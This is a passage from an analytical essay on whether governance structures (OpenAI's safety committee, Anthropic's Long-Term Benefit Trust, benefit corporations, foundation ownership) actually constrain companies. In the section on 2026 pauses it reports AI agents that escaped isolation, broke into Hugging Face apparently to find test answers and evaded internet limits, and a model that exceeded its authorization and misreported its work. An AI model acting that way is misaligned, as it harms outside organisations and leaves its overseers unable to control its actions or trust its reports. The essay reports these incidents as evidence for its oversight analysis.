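| How long does a refusal take? | Hours or days | Hours or days, if four directors agree |
| How long does it take to replace a director? | Days, if a successor is ready | Days, if a successor is ready; the Trust left one seat empty for about five months |

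At OpenAI, staff who object to a launch must first get their objection to the Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, receives any safety report that goes to the company's directors. But if executives settle the dispute among themselves, he may never hear of it unless he asks or someone tells him directly. Once the committee knows, it can meet the same day and halt the launch, whatever the delay costs the company.

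The chief executive could appeal to the Foundation's board, which can change the committee's membership. If most of that board's members also sit on the company's board, the people deciding whether to keep the committee's chair must also explain a lost quarter to investors. They could remove him within days. His best protection may be how bad that would look, because their motive would be hard to hide and the attorneys general would have good reason to investigate.

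At Anthropic, the staff could take their objection to the board's safety and risk committee. KSL names Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, as its members. According to loops, both owe their seats to the Trust. If they bring the matter to the full board, a majority can order the chief executive to wait and dismiss him if he refuses. If the Trust's three directors want to delay and the shareholders' three want to launch, the seventh director decides. If that person supports the delay, the founders can do little about it quickly, because they cannot remove any of the four directors on their own. A director who says no is therefore quite secure at Anthropic, perhaps more so than a committee member at OpenAI.

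If the Trust's directors side with the chief executive, the trustees can still try to stop the launch, but they may not know about it. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but selling customers access to a model might not count as a transfer. If the trustees do find out, they have to remove their own directors and appoint replacements who agree with them. Removing directors without replacing them would make matters worse, because the founders' three directors would then be a majority of those who remained. Even three new directors would need the seventh director to join them. The trustees might manage all this over a weekend if they already had successors lined up, but otherwise the model would have been on sale for months by the time they finished.

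A deadlocked board favors a launch, because executives normally release products without a board vote and stopping them takes a majority. At OpenAI, a launch also goes ahead if its committee stays silent, but the committee is small and can act without support from the rest of the company. Safety staff have little protection at either company; trustees, for example, can replace a director but cannot reinstate a dismissed engineer.

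### How real is the trustees' power?

On the more favorable reading, the Trust's control over directors is real power because it makes dramatic interventions unnecessary. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted directors who would be accountable for their decisions at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond Anthropic. The company does not expect the trustees to interfere day to day. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* observed that directors know who put them on the board and why, and they may act accordingly without being told. Investors cannot fire the trustees or outvote them on their own seats. When Anthropic introduced Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, it described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI."

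This view is persuasive when the question is what kind of company Anthropic will be in ten years. Three careful directors, chosen well in advance, can influence hundreds of decisions that no trustee sees. They can insist on good testing before anyone has committed to a launch date.

On a less favorable reading, the trustees' power is indirect, slow and shared with the people they are supposed to oversee. Gadinis told Boston 25 News that the Trust cannot determine its directors' everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of them if it disagrees with them. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it elected most of the board. NDTV Profit found no power to do so in the 2026 prospectus. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, but the trustees need a majority of directors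 willing to do it.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a skeptical post from 2024, adds that a trust agreement could leave the trustees weak even if its drafters didn't intend to. Trustees have to be able to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and it is easy to write rules that don't let them. The founders' special share, which came after the post, makes the problem harder.

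Legal power can also fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their clear authority to dismiss Altman. He returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable stock. Two of the three directors who had fired him and not changed sides were leaving the board. TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that this could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a similar reversal was possible there.

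Israel's assurance is awkward for anyone who relies on the Trust to stop the company from taking a risk. Investors wanted to hear that a few outsiders could not suddenly upend Anthropic, but the public might need outsiders with that power if the company's leaders are about to do something reckless. Anthropic can make such an upheaval unlikely by appointing sensible people who talk to one another, but it cannot promise investors that it is impossible while also promising the public that the trustees could cause one.

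The less favorable reading seems right about a launch that is days away, at least while the founders are united. The trustees probably could not stop it against the founders' wishes unless the seventh director agreed with the trustees. OpenAI's safety committee could stop a launch if it heard about the danger and its members were willing to defy colleagues from the company's board. Each company could fix much of its weakness without copying the other. OpenAI could bar all safety committee members, not just the chair, from the company's board. Anthropic could send serious safety objections to the trustees before a launch and let the directors they elect delay the launch for 30 days, giving the Trust time to fill any empty seats.

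## Have these structures changed what AI companies did?

A structure constrained a company only if the company acted differently because of it. A delayed launch is weak evidence on its own, since a conventional company might have delayed too. The most convincing evidence would be a case where executives wanted to go ahead, someone whose power came from the structure objected, and the company gave way even though doing so significantly hurt it. The public record probably misses some cases of constraint, because executives may quietly drop a plan they expect the board to reject.

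### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need investors' permission, and directors elected by investors would have been very unlikely to fire him without asking them. The structure therefore changed what OpenAI did, but only for the five days before Altman returned as chief executive.

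OpenAI's directors lost because their legal control of the company could not stop its staff from leaving. About 700 employees threatened to go, and Microsoft offered to hire them. If the directors had held out, they would have kept the company's name, contracts and code, while the same researchers built much the same systems inside a conventional corporation. No rule required the directors to take Altman back, but they did so because refusing might have destroyed the company they were supposed to supervise.

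Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the affair to argue that people who guard a company's mission can do too much as well as too little. In a summary for EIN Presswire, they say the directors nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They think this danger can explain why the designers of Anthropic's governance let a large majority of investors fire its trustees.

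The claim about investors is well supported, but the claim about the mission depends on why the directors dismissed Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, later testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Another former director, Helen Toner, testified that the nonprofit's mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News. Distrust and concern about safety are more closely connected than the review's finding suggests, because directors can't supervise a chief executive's safety decisions if they can't believe what he tells them.

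The affair showed that the OpenAI board's formal control did not survive pressure from staff and investors. It is weaker evidence on whether a board can stop a dangerous release, because no particular model was at issue. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that the groups surrounding AI companies may threaten their missions more than traditional shareholders do. Anthropic's structure mainly limits what investors can do with their votes, so a similar walkout could happen there. Directors who could point to a specific danger might keep more staff on their side than OpenAI's directors did with a vague charge about candor.

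The crisis also influenced who would later supervise OpenAI. Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that many of the people who sit on both of the company's boards joined after Altman's return.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

At the end of 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit would instead own shares in a public benefit corporation (PBC) and spend the proceeds on charity, according to The Elysian. Former employees and other critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped this part of the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

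This is the clearest case in which a mission lock changed what an AI company did, but the people guarding the mission deserve little credit. OpenAI's own board had backed the plan and changed course because the company had begun as a charity, which gave two public officials authority to challenge what happened to the charity's assets. xAI had no such history, and it gave up its public benefit status without needing anyone's approval.

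OpenAI gave up less in the reversal than it might seem. It still ended the profit caps, as investors in the 2024 funding round had insisted. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the final agreement, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The attorneys general preserved someone's power to block a future release, which is valuable, but they did not block any release themselves.

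Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, tried to enforce its charitable purpose through a private lawsuit. He accused OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked for up to $134 billion, according to Local News Matters. The trial took place in 2026 before a jury whose verdict could only advise the judge. OpenAI argued that Musk mainly wanted to damage a competitor.

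The suit did not undo the restructuring. In September 2026, months after the trial, the nonprofit still had the power to appoint OpenAI's directors, and the company was preparing to list its shares. The trial was useful mainly as a source of evidence about whether OpenAI's governance constrained it, because people who normally say little about the company's internal decisions testified under oath.

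### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic faced pressure from a customer, the Pentagon, rather than from investors. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Dario Amodei publicly refused to drop them. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

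The contract itself was worth up to $200 million, about 0.6% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque takes the revenue figure from the company's amended filing. The designation could have cost far more, and Amodei could not have known how far the government would go. The refusal was a real sacrifice, even if it also won Anthropic some customers and recruits.

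It is much less clear that the structure caused the refusal. Amodei presented it as a matter of conscience, and there is no public evidence that the Trust took part. The structure may have helped by preventing Amazon and Google from replacing Anthropic's board. Both companies invest in Anthropic and sell to the government, but nobody has shown that either wanted to replace the board.

Other companies' behavior also suggests that the convictions of leaders and staff mattered more than corporate structure. OpenAI, whose directors must put the mission first on safety questions, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to reveal whether its safety committee reviewed that contract. After employees protested, Google, a conventional corporation, decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon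 contract for analyzing drone footage.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed a security failure that it had several chances to prevent. From May 12, 2026, AI agents that the company was training and testing communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

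The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. They carried out more than 17,000 actions in a weekend, and OpenAI took another week to realize that its models were responsible.

*Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. The committee oversees development as well as releases, so it could have demanded a halt if it had known. As far as the public record shows, the staff on duty made one of OpenAI's most important safety decisions of the year.

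After the attack, OpenAI suspended many research tasks in which models could run code or reach the internet. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research." The company estimated that its new monitoring system would need about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

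OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, a separate model that seemed able to find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks. Anthropic had once promised to pause in comparable circumstances but withdrew the promise that February.

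These pauses were genuine restraint, but the committee's role in them is uncertain. In its first public account of the attack, OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the investigation and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. Neither the August announcement nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explained the decision to resume, mentions the committee. A conventional company whose software had just broken into another business would also have had strong reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers.

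In late September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

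By shelving the model, OpenAI gave up an upgrade rather than a product line, since it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. The model's faults would also have made it hard to sell, because few businesses want to pay for a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A harder test of OpenAI's governance would be a model that customers love and that is dangerous only to other people.

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee has constrained the company is testimony from the Musk trial. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that the committee had often caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. This is close to a genuine constraint, because people outside management used a power the structure gave them and the company complied.

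Kolter did not say publicly which models the committee delayed or for how long, and he testified before the Hugging Face attack, so neither request can explain the pauses that followed it. OpenAI created the committee in 2024, so the delays may predate the agreement with the attorneys general. Kolter said he met no pushback, which could mean that executives respected the committee's authority or that the delays were too short to cost the company much. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the dates of the delays and the reasons for them, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

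There is less evidence of this kind for Anthropic. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during tests, and in August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. There is no public sign that the Trust prompted either step. One of the four board seats the Trust could fill was empty throughout this period.

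Outsiders can't tell whether the Trust has worked as its defenders expect, with well-chosen directors giving good advice in private, or whether the trustees have done nothing. Stokel-Walker quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's first year under the agreement

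OpenAI kept most of its promises to the attorneys general in the first year, at least on paper. The coalition Not For Private Gain counts 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It opposed the original plan and still regards the final one as a loss for the public, but its September 2026 review rated many of the commitments as met or presumably met. The commitments most important for safety are below.

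| Commitment | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | It retained both powers | Met |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 | Met |
| The safety committee can delay or halt releases | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay | Met, though few details are public |
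| Directors consider only the mission on safety questions | The rule is in the charter, but OpenAI continued risky tests after several warnings | Unclear |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | No public evidence of staff dedicated to oversight | Doubtful |

Christiano is a stronger appointment than the agreement required. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on testing advanced models for the American government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he will sit on the safety committee and observe the company's board without a vote. OpenAI presents his appointment as evidence that it wants people who will challenge its assumptions. He adds expertise to the committee, but he and Kolter are only two of the Foundation's 11 directors.

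A campaign website, *OpenAI Report Card*, judges the company more harshly. Its makers had complained to Bonta about the overlapping boards in May 2026, so they are not neutral. Some of their criticisms are stronger than others.

They say that OpenAI met the requirement for a second independent director "at the last minute," but by their own account Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. They are right that the appointment met only the minimum number required, since OpenAI had added two other directors to both boards in July.

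They also say that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. OpenAI's 2023 mission statement promised AI that "safely benefits humanity," and Mint reported that a later tax form omits "safely." But that form covers 2024, before the attorneys general accepted the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since then. The omission may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it does not breach the agreement.

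A third charge is that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, just before the Hugging Face attack. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) instead reports that OpenAI dissolved the team after the attack and gave its duties to other groups. If so, the change could not have contributed to the attack, but OpenAI still broke up a safety team in a year when it badly needed one.

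The website's best point is that trial documents show Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo holding personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. A mission-only rule requires people to ignore such interests, though having them doesn't show that anyone traded safety for profit. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

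OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, was also out of date when the company needed it. In it, OpenAI said it would add safeguards for models at the "Critical" level of risk before any model reached that level. OpenAI placed Astra there on September 1 without having published an updated framework. The company did develop new protections and reported test results. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Those results count in OpenAI's favor, but the company chose its safeguards and judged whether they were good enough at a time when it wanted to launch.

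Staffing is probably the most serious weakness. The safety committee's members are part-time directors, and they supervise a company where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a single incident. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He may have meant only that the nonprofit does no safety research. But if its directors see giving away money as their main job, their power over releases will depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

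### Companies without a mission lock

Alphabet and Meta have no mission lock, yet in 2026 they behaved in some of the same ways as companies that do. Meta's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, but this is weaker evidence, since a company may abandon a model because it isn't good enough.

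Meta, a conventional company, delayed a model for safety reasons in the same season as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the delays probably had some shared cause. All three companies had seen agents escape from tests and faced worried customers and officials. A delay alone is therefore poor evidence that a mission lock changed a company's behavior. OpenAI's committee might still have made its delays longer or its safeguards better.

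Comparing Anthropic with Alphabet and Meta provides little evidence of how a company under ordinary shareholder control would behave. Alphabet and Meta pioneered the use of special shares that let founders outvote other investors, as Whitehead notes, so Zuckerberg can accept a costly delay without fearing that shareholders will replace him. Both companies lack a binding public purpose and independent trustees, but they do have protection from investors.

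Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct and finds that market pressure prevails under all of them. Because OpenAI has changed its structure more than once, she can also compare the company under different structures. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) states the finding more cautiously, saying that structure alone does not force companies to live up to their missions.

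The careful version, that a mission lock does not guarantee good conduct, is well supported. One locked company that put profit ahead of its mission is enough to show this, and OpenAI's attempt to end nonprofit control comes close to being that example. Her finding also deserves more weight than her small sample would suggest, because cautious founders are more likely to adopt a mission lock. Locked companies should therefore look somewhat more responsible even if the locks do nothing. If they don't, the locks probably don't have a large effect.

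Companies have not always put money ahead of their missions. Anthropic accepted serious commercial risk in its dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI delayed models at its committee's request. A comparison of three companies cannot detect small or occasional effects of governance structure, and it canneasily separate those effects from the companies' other differences. Google, for example, can pay for its research with its enormous advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside capital. Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self avoids the differences between companies, but its revenue, its rivals and the power of its models all changed along with its charter.

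The companies also influence one another. If OpenAI's committee delays a model and Google then feels able to take longer over its own, the two companies will look equally cautious, and the study will find no effect even though the committee slowed both.

Lévesque expects stock-market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission ahead of profit, but also to give activists new ways to press companies as shareholders. Anthropic is now publicly traded, which will test that prediction. If it becomes noticeably quicker to release risky models, the Trust will have failed at the job its founders created it to do.

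## How have mission locks fared in other industries?

The evidence from AI covers three companies over a few years. In other industries, thousands of American companies have become benefit corporations since 2010, and some Danish charitable foundations have owned businesses for generations. Researchers can therefore look for patterns that three AI companies are too small a sample to show, but they have learned more about how benefit corporations and foundation-owned businesses raise money and survive than about how they treat the public.

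### Benefit corporations

Publishing a report is probably the easiest of a benefit corporation's legal duties. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) looked in July 2014 for the reports of 123 companies that had become benefit corporations in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia by the end of 2012. Unlike Delaware, these states require companies to make their reports public. Of the 100 companies still active, eight had a report.

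Murray had expected 30% to 60% of the companies to comply. He contacted all those without a website within a single week, so that word would not spread and prompt others to rush out a report. Twenty-two of them did not answer, but excluding those 22 raises the compliance rate only to about 10%.

Most of these companies were young, and some managers may not have known the rules. One told Murray that her company had no report because it was still "in pilot mode without revenue," although the law makes no such exception. A missing report also doesn't prove that a company neglected its mission. More than half of S&P 500 companies publish social responsibility reports, according to *Benefit Corporations* (Wilburn and Wilburn, 2019), and most of them have no benefit status that requires it. Large companies have staff to write reports and many people asking for them. Anthropic and OpenAI do too,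 so they will probably report on time. Murray's result is more worrying for duties that outsiders cannot easily check, such as weighing the interests of strangers before a launch.

Michael Dorff, the law professor who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, has called benefit corporation laws "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools." Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees but is more pessimistic, concluding that the laws at best help companies that already want to behave responsibly. McDonnell (2026), in *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, thinks the benefit corporation form is a reasonable choice for founders and investors but is less sure that it improves conduct.

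PBC status has mostly not deterred investors. In *The Future or Fancy*, an early study of venture investment in PBCs, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon concluded that investors were coming to accept the form, though PBC status might be a secondary factor in their decisions. They expected such investment to stay concentrated in small, new firms for some time, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since become very large exceptions.

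Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, studied every public benefit corporation (PBC) registered in Delaware through 2024, more than 6,000 companies. They found that 11.2% raised venture capital within three years of founding, compared with 5.6% of ordinary Delaware startups. The gap remained when they accounted for industry, location and year of incorporation, and when they left out investors dedicated to social impact.

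Chen and Mezzanotti conclude that public benefit corporation (PBC) status mainly helps founders with a mission find investors who share it. Funds with stated social aims were more likely to invest in PBCs. When states restricted public pension funds to considering only financial returns, venture investment in local PBCs fell and founders created fewer of them. PBC status may not attract money by itself, since nearly 80% of the companies that both converted to the form and raised venture capital converted after their first venture investment.

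That finding makes comparisons of conduct hard to interpret. In a group of 100 founders, 50 might care about pollution and keep their factories clean under any legal form. If those 50 choose PBC status and the others don't, PBCs will look much cleaner than other companies even though the status changed nothing. To measure the effect of PBC status, researchers would need to study companies that adopted it for reasons unrelated to their founders' values, and measure their pollution rather than their fundraising.

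Venture-backed PBCs also did at least as well as comparable companies when their investors sold their stakes or took them public. Chen and Mezzanotti see this as evidence that investment in PBCs is not just for show. It could mean that a mission helps a business, or at least doesn't hurt it, but it could equally mean that few of these companies gave up much money for their missions.

### Companies owned by foundations

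An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business and aims mainly to preserve it. Denmark has about 400 foundations that own companies, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. These companies include the shipping group Maersk and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Foundation ownership determines who holds the votes, which a PBC's stated purpose does not.

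*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with Danish companies that had other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies kept the same owners for longer, replaced their managers less often, carried less debt and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

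Thomsen and colleagues attribute the results to how foundations are set up. The founder gives up the shares irrevocably, so heirs cannot sell them, and the foundation has no owners who can demand dividends. Managers can then make promises that take decades to keep, because employees and suppliers expect the same owner to be there when the promises fall due.

Founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has become profitable, which may partly explain why these companies last so long. A company can also last without benefiting the public, and a foundation could preserve a cigarette maker just as well. The Danish evidence supports the limited claim that owners without a profit motive can keep control of a large business for a very long time and tend to run it patiently. That patience would help an AI company delay a dangerous model only if the company already wanted to.

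### Ben & Jerry's

In 2000 Unilever paid a reported $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield had founded. The merger agreement called for an independent board to lead the company's social mission and protect its brand (Magic Baltimore, *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*). But the board's authority depended on a contract with Unilever, the owner it was supposed to restrain.

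The arrangement held for about two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and relations with Unilever broke down. Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever in 2024, accusing it of censoring the company's statements on Gaza and forcing out a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

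In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as Magnum, which took over the dispute. Within weeks, only the chief executive and one director appointed by Unilever remained on the independent board. Magnum said the others had become "ineligible," some for serving too long and others for alleged misconduct, and denied removing them. The ousted chair, Anuradha Mittal, has sued for defamation, saying the companies vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum accuses her of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

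Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation joined the board's lawsuit against Magnum in March 2026. The foundation said Magnum had stopped its funding, while Magnum said it remained committed to paying, Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

In August a federal judge dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the judge read the merger agreement as barring both the independent directors and the foundation from suing on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors, who are meant to protect the company's mission, thus lost much of their power to defend their own seats in court. They could still challenge new rules on who may serve, and sue on their own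 behalf over payments that Unilever allegedly missed.

Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the appointments were improper and meant to weaken the mission, which a company spokesperson denied. The new directors have experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). They may turn out to be excellent, but they have just seen the owner remove their predecessors, so they have good reason to be careful about offending it.

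Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand* reported that by late October 2026 the founders were exploring a deal to separate the brand from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale. Cohen conceded that he could only try to build public pressure on the company, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

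The owner's position has some merit, because a subsidiary's political decisions can be expensive for a parent that never agreed with them. Fried and Reiter's paper about mission guardians who do too much has Ben & Jerry's in its title. But the agreement let the owner argue that its critics no longer qualified to sit on the board. Anthropic's trustees, who elect their own successors, are better protected against this, unless their trust agreement lets somebody else disqualify them.

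### Danone and Etsy

Danone, the French yogurt and bottled water company, wrote a social and environmental mission into its statutes in June 2020 under a French law passed the year before. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, had championed the change, and shareholders approved it almost unanimously. A committee would monitor the company's progress on the mission, but it had no say over who ran Danone.

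Nine months later, the board dismissed Faber after a campaign by activist investment funds. The funds complained mainly that Danone's returns lagged behind those of its rivals, so his dismissal does not show that they objected to the mission, which Danone kept in its statutes. The case does show that such a text does little to protect the person most committed to it. The shareholders' overwhelming vote for the mission was also weak evidence of their commitment, because they kept the power to replace the people who would carry it out.

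Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had an even weaker lock. In 2012 it became a certified B Corp, a label that companies can buy from the nonprofit B Lab if they meet its standards. Murray notes that B Lab charged between $500 and more than $50,000 a year, depending on a company's revenue. To stay certified, B Lab required Etsy to become a benefit corporation, which is a legal form separate from the label.

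Etsy went public in 2015 as a conventional corporation. In 2017, under pressure from investors over its costs, the board replaced the chief executive and the company cut jobs. Etsy then let its certification lapse rather than become a PBC. B Lab could withdraw the certification, but it had no vote at Etsy and could not force the company to change course. Listed companies can also move the other way. The software company Veeva Systems became a PBC in 2021, eight years after going public, according to Boston 25 News.

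### Hershey

The chocolate company Hershey had a much stronger lock. Its founder, Milton Hershey, left his fortune to a trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children. The trust held more than three-quarters of the company's votes, so no outside investor could force a sale.

In 2002 the trustees themselves decided to sell the company, because most of the school's wealth was in its stock and they wanted to spread the risk. Employees and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs and their town. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was then running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and a judge temporarily blocked it. In September the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the plan.

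It is unclear whether Fisher was defending the mission, though people often describe this as a mission lock that held. The trust existed for the school's children, who might well have been better off with a more varied portfolio. He mainly protected the company's independence and the town, whose residents could vote for him. An outside enforcer can stop the people who control a lock from undoing it, but it has its own interests.

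### What the survivors had in common

| Company | What the lock controlled | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Social mission and brand, under a contract | Independent directors, with limited rights to sue | The owner replaced most of the board |
| Danone | A purpose in the statutes | Mainly shareholders | The purpose survived, but its champion lost his job |
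| Etsy | Use of a private label | B Lab, by withdrawing the label | Etsy gave up the label |
| Hershey | Most of the votes | The attorney general and a court | The trustees abandoned the sale |

The clearest difference is voting control. No one could outvote the Hershey trust or the Danish foundations, while owners at the other three companies could replace or ignore the people guarding the mission. Voting control was not enough at Hershey, though, because the trustees themselves wanted to sell. An official with authority over the charity had to stop them, much as two attorneys general later preserved nonprofit control at OpenAI.

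Finances mattered too. Hershey was profitable, and the Danish companies carried little debt, so they seldom depended on impatient investors. Etsy's chief executive and Faber lost their jobs when shareholders were unhappy with the results. The mission also has to fit the business. Activism was part of Ben & Jerry's appeal to customers, and serious trouble began when the board took a position that its owner found costly.

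Four famous cases cannot show which of these features matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. Steady profits make it easier to keep an owner that never sells, and such an owner can wait out a bad year. Still, the pattern is a reason to trust voting control more than a stated purpose, and to ask who could intervene if the people holding the votes changed their minds.

### How AI differs

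OpenAI and Anthropic have copied the most durable feature of mission locks in other industries, which is that investors cannot simply vote out the mission's guardians. But both companies need capital, which gives investors other ways to apply pressure, as OpenAI's investors did over the profit caps. A Danish foundation whose company pays for its own growth rarely faces such pressure, and an AI company with enormous computing bills will find it harder to resist.

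A stock-market listing also weakens the matching between companies and investors that Chen and Mezzanotti describe. A founder can choose a venture fund that shares the company's mission, but anybody can buy listed shares. Many of Anthropic's public investors may have bought the stock for its growth without ever reading the purpose in its charter.

The speed of AI development puts courts at a disadvantage. Hershey's trustees could not complete their sale immediately, so the attorney general had time to go to court. In the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit, the court took 21 months just to decide which claims could go forward. During that time OpenAI announced a plan to end nonprofit control, withdrew it and completed a different restructuring. A company can release a new model in a day, and a court that later finds a breach cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or undo an attack carried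 out with the model.

The most important difference between these companies and AI companies is who gets hurt when a mission lock fails. Ben & Jerry's customers can see what the company stands for, and Cohen has threatened Magnum with a boycott. Hershey's neighbors knew what they stood to lose and had an attorney general who wanted their votes. The victims of a pathogen made with an AI model's help might live in another country and never have used the model. The model's customers might prefer a version with fewer safeguards because it would refuse fewer of their requests.

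## Do good commitments make later misconduct easier, or easier to forgive?

A mission lock could be worse than useless if it made people inside the company less careful, or if it led outsiders to forgive failures they would otherwise punish. Moral licensing is the tendency to feel freer to act badly after doing good or committing to do it. On this theory, an executive who has handed control of her board to a safety trust might approve a launch that would have troubled her at an ordinary company. Psychologists have published hundreds of articles on licensing, but the evidence for it has weakened considerably over the past decade. The remaining evidence suggests that it happens mainly when other people are watching.

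### Credits and credentials

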